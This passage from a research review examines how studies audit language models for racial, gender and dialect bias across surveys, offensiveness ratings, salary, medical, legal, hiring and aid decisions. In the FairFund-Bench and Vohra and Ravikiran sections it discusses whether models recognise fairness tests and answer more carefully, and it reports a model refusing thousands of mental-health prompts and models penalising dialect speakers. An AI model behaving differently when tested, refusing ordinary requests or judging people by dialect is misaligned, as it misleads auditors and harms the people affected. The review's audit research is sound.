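If a model gives the acceptable answer for nearly everyone, it will be least accurate about the groups that choose that answer least often. But the acceptable answer was also more left-leaning on all nine questions, so the models' default political lean may explain part of the result. Questions on which left and right barely differ could distinguish between the two explanations, but only two of the nine come close to meeting that condition.

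The researchers then asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, and replaced loaded words with neutral ones. These changes brought the answers closer to the real ones in two of the three models. But the test used only ten questions, and most of the improvements might not carry over to others. Switching to the third person alone gave a more reliable improvement, mainly in the smaller Llama model. Asking the models to be sincere or to think analytically did not consistently help.

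### Whose ratings of offensive text do models match?

A website that uses a model to find offensive comments relies on the model's judgement of what is offensive. *Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared four models' ratings with those in POPQUORN, a collection of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness and emails rated for politeness. A representative sample of Americans had rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' ratings were closest to those of White people and women.

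The result for women weakened when the researchers expanded the study to nine models and retitled it *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. Most models' politeness ratings were slightly closer to women's than to men's, but only one model showed a significant difference between men and women on offensiveness. On both tasks, the models' ratings were still closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters.

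The number of raters could account for part of that difference. Comments in the collection have about eight ratings each, and 79% of the raters were White and 13% Black, so a typical comment has six or seven White raters and one Black rater. One person's rating tends to be further from their group's overall average than the mean of six ratings is, so even a model that predicted both groups' averages equally well would usually be further from the Black rating.

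A second team used the same collection but found no closer match with women. A third used different data and found that GPT-4's judgements of hate speech were closest to those of Asian Americans. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tried to explain such conflicts by running the same models on five datasets with about 220,000 ratings in total.

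The table, from the researchers' 2025 version, shows how closely GPT-4o mini's ratings tracked each racial group's. The figures are correlations, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. A dash means the researchers had too few raters, or none, from that group.

| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
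| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five datasets, ranging from 0.05 to 0.25. Small numbers of Black raters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it also appeared in the first dataset, where they made up a third of the total. The models were almost as close to Asian raters as to White raters in NLPositionality, but much less close to them in POPQUORN. They were slightly closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. Conclusions about gender, or about Asian and Hispanic raters, would therefore depend heavily on which dataset a researcher used.

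### How hard texts can look like racial bias

People agree about some comments and argue about others, and a model matches fewer raters when they disagree. This can create a gap between groups if one group happens to rate harder texts. Suppose a model matches 80% of ratings on easy texts and 40% on hard ones, whoever the rater is. One group rates 75 easy texts and 25 hard ones, and the other rates 25 easy and 75 hard:

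- first group: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%
- second group: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

The model appears to be 20 points worse at matching the second group, but the raters' group had no effect on any single text. Sun and colleagues compared the groups' ratings of the same texts, so the difficulty of the texts explains conflicts between datasets better than it explains the racial gap they found.

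Alipour and colleagues tested difficulty, a rater's sensitivity (a tendency to find texts more offensive than other raters do), and how closely a rater agreed with others of the same race or gender. Models more often matched raters who were sensitive or who agreed with their group. Race, gender and differences between the datasets together explained very little of the variation in whether a model and a rater gave the same answer. Adding the three factors and the offensiveness of the text explained far more, though still a modest share.

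That comparison may understate the importance of demographics. The researchers calculated all the added factors from the same human ratings that the model's answers were compared with, and a rater who gives unusual answers will match any model less often. Sensitivity may also be part of a racial difference. If Black raters tend to find more comments offensive, for example because more of the abuse is aimed at them, adjusting for sensitivity removes some of the difference that a website should know about.

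The racial gap remained after the adjustment. Black raters' odds of matching the model were about 7% lower than White raters' before the adjustment and 11% lower after it. Since the models matched about 60% of all ratings, an 11% drop in the odds would lower that to about 57%. A small advantage for Hispanic raters disappeared after the adjustment.

### Telling a model to rate as a member of a group

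A website might try to correct such a gap by asking the model to judge a comment as a Black person would. Santurkar and colleagues found that this kind of instruction brought models' survey answers only modestly closer to those of the group named, and Sun and colleagues found no consistent benefit for ratings. The instruction helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a comment, but made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black raters' politeness ratings.

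*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) explains why the results vary so much. The researchers had 23 open-weight models rate the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The comment and email tasks use POPQUORN, as Sun and colleagues did, so they are not an independent check on those findings. When given no instruction about the rater, all the post-trained models gave ratings closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. These models were still closest to White raters when the researchers equalised the number of raters per text, though the gaps shrank.

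The researchers then told the models which group to represent. For the models without post-training, this improved the match with every group on average. For the post-trained models, it worsened the match with Black raters, most of all on offensive comments, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters overall and by 0.087 for Black women. The table shows how far each group's real offensiveness ratings were from the overall average and how far the instruction moved the post-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

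| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models raised their ratings about 50% too much for Black raters, and raised them for women although women's real ratings were almost average. This resembles the exaggerated differences in simulated surveys. But exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the match with Black raters became worse, because a rise of 0.080 from the human average would still have left the models closer to Black raters than no change. The models' starting point also matters, because on offensive comments, raising the ratings moved the post-trained models further from the human ratings.

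On politeness, the same kind of shift instead brought the models closer to the human ratings. Without an instruction, the models rated the emails 0.38 on average, far below the human average of 0.58. Naming a group usually raised the ratings, which improved the match even when that group's real ratings were below average. Only 5 of the 11 group descriptions shifted the models' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from the average. A researcher who tested only politeness might therefore conclude that the models had learned to rate emails as each group does, when the instruction had mostly corrected ratings that were too low for every group.

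Members of a group also disagree with one another, which limits what any such instruction can achieve. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* cites *Beyond Demographics* (2025) as evidence that a person's past ratings predict their judgements better than demographic labels do.

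## Different signals of the same group

Most audits use one kind of cue to tell a model a person's group, usually a name or a stated label, and treat the result as the model's response to the group itself. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether other cues for the same group give the same result. They gave 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each prompt, a user in the United States asked whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, so they could treat any gap between groups as bias.

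The table shows one of the medical prompts without a cue and in its four other forms.

| Cue | What the model received |
|---|---|
| None | "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days", and a question about seeing a doctor |
| Name | The same text, after a memory note giving the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", and the same question |
| Earlier conversation | The same text, after a real chat in which a Black man asked about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power |
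| Explicit label | The same text, after a memory note describing the user as a Black male |

The memory notes imitate the details that some chatbots store about their users. The dialect is African American English. It has its own consistent grammar, and many but not all Black Americans speak it. A small OpenAI model translated the prompts into the dialect, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two.

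### Correlating the changes

For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. They then checked whether two cues changed the same prompts in the same way. In an invented example, a model changes its suggested salary for three jobs like this:

| Job | Black name | White name | Black user's dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +$1,000 | +$2,000 | −$1,000 |
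| Driver | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |
| Engineer | +$3,000 | +$4,000 | −$2,000 |

The changes for Black and White names have a correlation of exactly 1. The changes for a Black name and for dialect have a correlation of only about 0.6, although both signal a Black user.

The real results had the same pattern. Changes for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while changes for the same group under different cues correlated at about 0.66. Names and explicit labels correlated fairly strongly, at 0.84. Dialect had the weakest correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

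The form of the cue therefore affected the answers more than the group did. But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated Black and White users equally. In the invented example, the correlation is perfect even though the model suggests $1,000 less for the Black name in every job.

The design also explains some of the contrast. Two prompts with different names contain the same memory note and differ in one word, so any reaction to the note itself appears in both. Noise may also have lowered the correlations for dialect, because each prompt had only one dialect version. Each list of names supplied 100 Black names, so the average for names is much steadier.

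### Where the gap changed direction

To measure bias directly, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users (the share of yes answers or the suggested salary) by the average for White users. A ratio of 1 means no gap. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios that different cues produced.

| Task | Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-5.2 | 0.993 | 1.077 |
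| Medical | Llama 3.1 | 0.983 | 1.025 |
| Medical | OLMo-2 | 1.001 | 1.075 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.959 | 1.024 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Legal | OLMo-2 | 0.984 | 1.063 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 |
| Salary | Llama 3.1 | 0.994 | 1.015 |
| Salary | OLMo-2 | 0.920 | 1.006 |

The researchers counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% ranges that did not overlap. They found at least one reversal in eight of the nine combinations for race and eight of the nine for gender. This standard is lenient because neither ratio has to differ clearly from 1. For example, Llama's legal answers count as a reversal even though the highest ratio rounds to exactly 1.

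Only three combinations in the table have ratios at least 1% below equality for one cue and at least 1% above it for another. One is GPT-5.2's legal advice. Depending on the cue, the model said yes to Black users about 4% less often or 2% more often than to White users. It said yes to roughly a third of the legal questions, so these differences are about one percentage point.

An audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as getting the direction wrong, but the count includes cases where one cue shows a gap and the majority shows none. The majority conclusion is not necessarily right, since three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, which gave names more influence on it than other kinds of cue.

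The largest gap came from dialect, with OLMo-2 suggesting salaries about 8% lower when the user wrote in African American English. Unlike the other comparisons, however, this one uses the ordinary prompt without a cue as its White version. The gap therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt at all, as in the emergency audits' comparisons with unlabelled patients.

Differences between cues were often larger than differences between races. In a repeat test on 150 medical prompts, GPT-5.2 advised seeking care in 72% to 92% of cases, depending on the cue. Noise can't explain that range, since the averages varied by only about one point between runs.

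### How strongly a cue signals race, and what else it changes

One explanation is that models recognise some cues much more readily than others. The researchers asked each model to guess whether the user was Black or White, or to answer "unknown". The table shows how often each model identified a user with a Black cue as Black.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
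| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Name, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

If an audit uses earlier conversations to signal the user's race and finds no gap, the model may not have picked up the user's race. Asking the model to guess it is only a rough check, since a model may respond to a signal that it doesn't name.

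GPT-5.2 recognised Black users four times as often from one list of names as from another. Yet the changes in judgements caused by different lists correlated at about 0.99. This suggests that most of the change came from adding any name at all, rather than from the race it implied.

The other explanation is that a cue also changes the prompt's length, wording or subject. Prompts averaged 42 words without a cue and 182 or 288 words with an earlier conversation, depending on which collection of chats the conversation came from. Earlier conversations also raised the reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade.

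Reading level was related to the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, but the direction varied. For each extra grade of reading level, OLMo-2 suggested a salary about $400 higher, while GPT-5.2 suggested one $254 lower. Reading level and race together explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama's answers.

OLMo-2 never classified a dialect user as Black, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Wording can therefore affect a model's answers even when its output doesn't identify the group. Black users who write in this dialect get the lower salary suggestion whether the model is reacting to race or to grammar, but a developer needs to know which it is to fix the problem.

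### Dialect and stated race

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had already found that dialect and stated race can produce opposite results. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations and asked 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to describe the writers. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets.

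When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive adjectives such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated most strongly with African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern strongly enough for a general bias against non-standard English to explain it.

The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a single tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases where the defendant used the dialect and 22.8% where the defendant used standard English. Real courts would not decide a case on one tweet, so these figures are better evidence of a bias than of the size of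 its effect in practice.

Post-training seemed to reduce bias based on stated race but not bias based on dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, which had learned from human ratings of its answers. The average for the dialect stayed at about −1. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

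Newer models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether the writers of short self-introductions were hireable. The models judged writers with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than those with White names, but judged writers who used African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than those who used standard English. Both differences appeared in all 19 models, although the name effect was too small to be statistically significant in any single model.

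An employer who tested only names could therefore conclude that a model slightly favours Black applicants and miss a large penalty against some of them. The size of the penalty is less certain than its direction, because Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions and the models judged them in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects.

Showing models both versions of a text together may have enlarged the gap in their ratings. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the paired tweets from Hofmann and colleagues on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the dialect versions scored worse on almost every trait, but most differences were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, DeepSeek-V3's differences grew by about half on average. Some versions of Llama did not show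 this increase.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect did not reduce the models' bias. In side-by-side comparisons, it increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. This is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' favourable results for stated race, because they asked about African Americans without showing the models any dialect text.

Studies may underestimate dialect bias if they use a model to translate prompts into African-American Vernacular English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models tended to use the dialect's grammatical features too rarely. Hofmann and colleagues had found stronger stereotypes in texts with more of these features.

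### Earlier conversations

Tonneau and colleagues took their questions from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), along with the idea of placing a real chat before each question. That study used 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their race, gender, age and other traits. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered questions placed after each conversation.

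Both models suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users, and Llama suggested higher ones to women. The largest of these gaps was just over $400. The models also recommended medical attention more often to most non-White groups than to White users. But most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only participants based in the United States.

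*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and a second collection of conversations. The largest significant gap between groups was $571 for suggested salaries and 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 answers out of 50, for the yes-or-no questions. Individual conversations had a much larger effect and could change the suggested salary by up to $20,000.

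The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. For instance, the models gave different salary advice after a chat about a job search than after one about travel. The models were also poor at identifying the user's group. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, identified users' ethnicity correctly 68% of the time, less often than the 73% it would have achieved by always guessing the most common group.

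Differences in what groups ask about can still create unequal outcomes. If one group asks more often about subjects on which a model gives worse advice, its members may get worse advice overall, and hiding their identities from the model would not prevent this.

### Why two studies report such different correlations

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues published a similar comparison, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, in January 2026. They tested seven models with two versions each of names, explicit labels and earlier conversations. The names and labels appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation. The earlier conversations came from either real people or other models.

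Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the six cues, far above the 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found. The studies measured different things, since Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves rather than the changes from an answer without a cue. A model will suggest a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever the cue, so the answers can correlate strongly even when each cue changes them differently.

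The cues still led to different conclusions about bias. The researchers compared groups by age, gender and race on eight tasks, for 24 comparisons per cue. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one of the 24, labels in the user's message in 20, and real conversations in nine. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine.

Studies that signalled age differently reached opposite conclusions about salaries. When users stated their age, the models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people, possibly because they assumed more experience. Kearney and colleagues, who signalled age through conversations, had found that models suggested lower salaries for older people.

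The difference between one and 20 significant results is less reliable than it looks, because Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each group but counted every answer as a separate observation. One conversation on an unusual topic could therefore look like an effect of race or age.

### Choosing a cue

The right cue to test depends on what information the model will receive in use. A résumé includes a name and often other clues, such as colleges and hobbies, and some résumé audits combine these. A chatbot usually has access to how a person writes and what they said earlier, and sometimes to a stored name. Medical notes may explicitly state a patient's sex or race. A test with names is therefore useful to an employer screening résumés, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect.

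Realistic cues, such as names, are harder to interpret than explicit labels. An explicit label changes little except the stated group, so it gives the clearest evidence that the group itself affects the answer. But users rarely state their group so directly, and a model may respond as if the label were a request for a tailored answer. A name can suggest social class as well as race. An employer who wants to know how applicants will fare should include the influence of class in the measured effect, whereas a researcher studying race alone would need to separate it.

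Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately instead of averaging them. Each cue also needs many examples, since a single name can create an apparent preference, as it did in the pain audit.

The effect on a whole group also depends on how many of its members give the signal. Suppose a quarter of Black users wrote to OLMo-2 in African American English and got salary suggestions 8% lower, while the rest got the same suggestions as White users. The average gap between Black and White users would be only 2%, although it would be 8% for those who wrote in the dialect.

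## One test repeated in hiring, lending and triage

Audits that disagree usually differ in their models, cases and questions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) kept the models and cases the same and changed the question. It gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 600 requests for charitable aid with medical costs, rent or education. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among several. Names were the only cue to race and gender.

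When the models rated requests one at a time, they scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When they ranked requests together, they placed Asian applicants 0.067 places below White ones on average, or about one place lower in every 15 rankings. Hispanic applicants were 0.044 places lower, which could be due to chance, and Black applicants were level with White ones. All the differences were small, and the preference clearly reversed only for Asian applicants.

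### Obvious and disguised comparisons

Some of Lukk's prompts contained the same appeal four times, each with a name from a different racial group. In the disguised version, the four appeals also described different situations, so the prompt looked less like a test of bias. The table shows how Lukk kept the comparison fair. The letters A to D stand for four appeals.

| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
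|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Each group gets every appeal once and every position once. So a stronger appeal or a better position helps all four groups equally, and any difference between their averages must come from the names or from chance.

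The typical model split the money equally every time when the appeals were identical, but in only 2% of the race comparisons when they were disguised. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102. Lukk suggests that models may recognise the identical appeals as a bias test and answer more carefully.

Chance could also explain part of the increase. These figures average the size of each model's gap, whichever group it favours, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. Such differences can arise in disguised comparisons but not in equal splits.

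The cause of a person's need affected the amount they received far more than their name did. Requests citing outside events, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those citing the applicant's own choice, such as quitting a job.

### The test in three other domains

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, three commercial (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). For each domain, they combined each of 12 invented profiles (résumés, credit files or emergency cases) with the 40 names Lukk had used.

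The models gave each application a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes or no, such as whether to shortlist the applicant or approve the loan. They also ranked applications in sets of four, and the instructions allowed ties. There were four kinds of set:

- one profile with four names, one from each racial group
- one profile with names from a single group, where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed
- four profiles of different quality with names from the four racial groups, which is the disguised comparison
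- four profiles of different quality with names from a single group, which shows how often the method finds a gap where none can exist

The researchers planned 36 comparisons across the three domains, the three kinds of answer, and four contrasts: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main test, which they chose before collecting any data, was whether the treatment of Black job applicants reversed between ratings and rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% range ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. The choice of group also weakens the test, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black applicants.

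### A smaller advantage in ratings

Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the 0.090-point gap in Lukk's study. An equivalence test narrowly ruled out a gap as large as Lukk's, because the data were compatible with gaps of up to 0.084 points.

A small advantage may well be real in lending, where it was 0.045 points, with a 95% range from 0.016 to 0.074. Chance would produce a difference that clear in roughly one of 400 tests of an unbiased model. That would be strong evidence from a single test, but it is not enough after correcting for 36 tests. In triage, the difference was almost zero.

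Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who created the profiles, found a preference in the same direction in *AgentFairBench*. They tested four models on White, Black and Hispanic names under several sets of instructions. Scores differed significantly between groups in four of 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. All four were in hiring, and White men scored lowest in each, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group.

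An earlier draft of that study reported a much larger effect because of a mistake in the noise floor. Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeat runs. But the spread tends to grow with the number of scores, and with six scores, noise alone produces an average spread about 2.25 times the average difference between two. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4, close to what an unbiased model would produce.

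For yes-or-no decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, with a range from −0.5 to 0.2. This narrow range describes only the 12 résumés tested. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the résumé is borderline, and a set of 12 may contain few such cases. Adding more models and names can't compensate for having so few résumés. Audits of single applicants have used hundreds of résumés or thousands of job advertisements.

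### What the ranking test could detect

Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see how small a bias their test could find. On a scale where 1 is roughly one place in the ranking, they measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the uncertainty ranges for both included zero. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 places is between 0.05 and 0.10, so the test could easily have missed it.

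After seeing the first hiring results, the researchers added 600 sets of disguised applications to the original 150. In the larger sample, the average ranks of Black and White applicants were within 0.008 places of each other, and the results ruled out a difference of more than 0.052 places in either direction. This excludes a ranking penalty of the size Lukk reported, but only in hiring. In lending and triage, the test had an 80% chance of detecting penalties of 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

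Even in hiring, the comparison is not exact, because the larger sample's result is for Black applicants and Lukk's 0.067-place penalty was for Asian applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's appeals on their five models. Asian applicants ranked 0.064 places below White ones, and Black applicants scored 0.193 points higher. Both differences went in the direction Lukk had reported, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. The rerun therefore can't confirm or rule out the researchers' tentative suggestion that something about aid requests causes the reversal.

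A mistake in one of the researchers' own checks shows how easily an audit can appear to find bias that isn't there. When they reworded the hiring instructions, one version seemed to produce a large penalty for Black applicants. But the check had assigned Black names to weaker résumés, which scored an average of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The penalty disappeared when the researchers compared applicants with the same résumés.

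The results may also depend on the reasoning settings and on the use of names as the demographic cue. Reasoning was off for four models and at its minimum for Gemini, where it can't be turned off. When the researchers let two models reason, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though the second figure is imprecise. Names also leave out much that can affect a decision. Triage audits that used explicit labels found that homelessness changed models' judgements of urgency, which is consistent with the near-zero result for names.

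### Ties and recognised tests

The table shows how the models treated the four kinds of set, and how often they identified each kind as a test of fairness. To find out whether a model could identify a test, the researchers showed it a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. The model chose from five options in one version of the question and answered in its own words in the other.

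| Set of four applications | Tied rankings | Identified as a fairness test, from options | Identified as a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

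The ties in the first row are weak evidence that the models ignore race, because the models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They may simply give equal ranks to applications that are otherwise identical. Real applicants seldom submit identical applications, so we can infer little from these ties about whether race would affect a choice between them.

The models treated a hobby just as they treated race, which also weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. Lukk based that argument on the models rarely splitting the money equally when only the cause of the need differed. A hobby is a better comparison, because a model may treat the cause of someone's need as relevant to how much help they should get.

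The recognition figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. In the last row, all four names came from the same group, so there was no racial or gender comparison, yet the models chose "fairness test" 74% of the time. The list of options probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they almost always recognised the obvious tests and almost never the disguised ones.

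These results don't show that models hide a bias when they recognise a test. Every set that they reliably recognised as a test also contained near-identical applications, so either the recognition or the similarity could explain the ties. A model that identifies a test when asked later may also not have considered the test's purpose while ranking.

Forbidding ties creates a different problem, because it can exaggerate a model's general preference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open-weight models choose between near-identical résumés for jobs in Sydney. When the models had to choose, they mostly took whichever résumé came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 39% of the rate of Anglo candidates. US regulators would normally treat that as a serious disparity. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time,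 and the disparity disappeared. But an employer with one vacancy still has to break a tie, so results from forced choices can matter in practice.

### List position and gender

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The comparison is too imprecise to show that position matters more than demographics, but position clearly had some effect, even though it has nothing to do with merit.

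Rozado found much larger effects of both position and gender when 22 models chose between two CVs for the same occupation. The study covered 70 occupations and 30,800 requests. Rozado submitted each pair twice, swapping the man's and woman's names the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. All 22 models significantly favoured women, and 21 significantly favoured the first candidate.

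Since each sex came first equally often, these two figures show how the effects combined. If a is the share of choices that went to the woman when she came first, and b is the share when she came second, then

(a + b) / 2 = 56.9%

(a + 100% − b) / 2 = 63.5%

This gives about 70% for a and 43% for b, so a woman had an advantage over a man when she was listed first and a disadvantage when she was listed second. An audit can cancel the effect of position by testing both orders, but if an employer presents each pair only once, the order will affect the applicants' chances.

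Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" removed the gender cue but introduced a slight preference for Candidate A (52.3% of choices). When Rozado gave each label equally often to men and women, the gender gap disappeared. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%.

When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, the difference between men's and women's scores was negligible and wasn't significant in any single model. This is a clearer effect of format than the one Vohra and Ravikiran were looking for. Comparison may only expose a slight preference that the models already have, since a preference that barely changes a score can still decide which of two nearly equal candidates a model picks.

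That may also be why position and gender mattered less in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. Their disguised sets deliberately mixed stronger and weaker applications, while Rozado's CVs were closely matched. The studies also used different models, with Rozado's dating from 2024 and 2025, so this explanation is untested.

### Multiple choice, scales and free text

The answer format can also change which model looks most biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on questions that invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths. The models answered by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with a statement, or in free text.

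Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. In free text, the models more often declined to choose either person, which lowered their bias scores. On the agreement scale, strong answers in opposite directions could average out to near zero, as opposite flips do in a matched-pair audit. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested stereotypes rather than decisions about applicants, but answer format could also affect a comparison between an audit that requires a yes or no and one that lets the model avoid answering.

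### Does fairness in one domain predict it in another?

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant bias in any domain, so their results can't show whether a model biased in one domain is also biased in others. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, compared eight models on 12 datasets from nine domains, including medicine, law, recruitment, education and translation. They converted each result to a score from 0 to 1, where higher means fairer, and concluded that fairness in one domain does not reliably predict fairness in another.

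Across the eight models, the published scores for recruitment and for a set of medical questions have a correlation of about 0.78, so the models that were fairer in one were usually fairer in the other. But most of this correlation comes from three small Llama models that did badly on both. Among the other five, it is only about 0.2, and five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The correlation between fairness scores in recruitment and legal judgment is about −0.88. The same three Llama models had the lowest fairness scores in recruitment and the highest in law. Their high legal scores are weak evidence of fairness, because the models performed poorly on the legal task for every group, which left little room for a gap between groups.

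Refusals distort some of the other scores. One Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental-health dataset, which lowered its fairness score. Unequal refusals can harm the people who receive them, but they are a different problem from biased judgements. One of the medical datasets measures whether misleading hints change a model's diagnosis, so it doesn't test demographic bias.

These problems make HALF weak evidence about how far bias carries over from one domain to another, but they don't explain all of the variation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 in recruitment and 0.36 on the medical questions. It scored 0.10 and 0.65 on the two mental-health datasets, so even two tests from the same domain can produce very different scores for the same model.

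## Hiring systems in use

Audits measure how a name or label changes a model's answer. Real hiring also depends on who applies, how the employer uses the answer and whether a recruiter overrules it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million real applications that 3.4 million people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, assessed them all.

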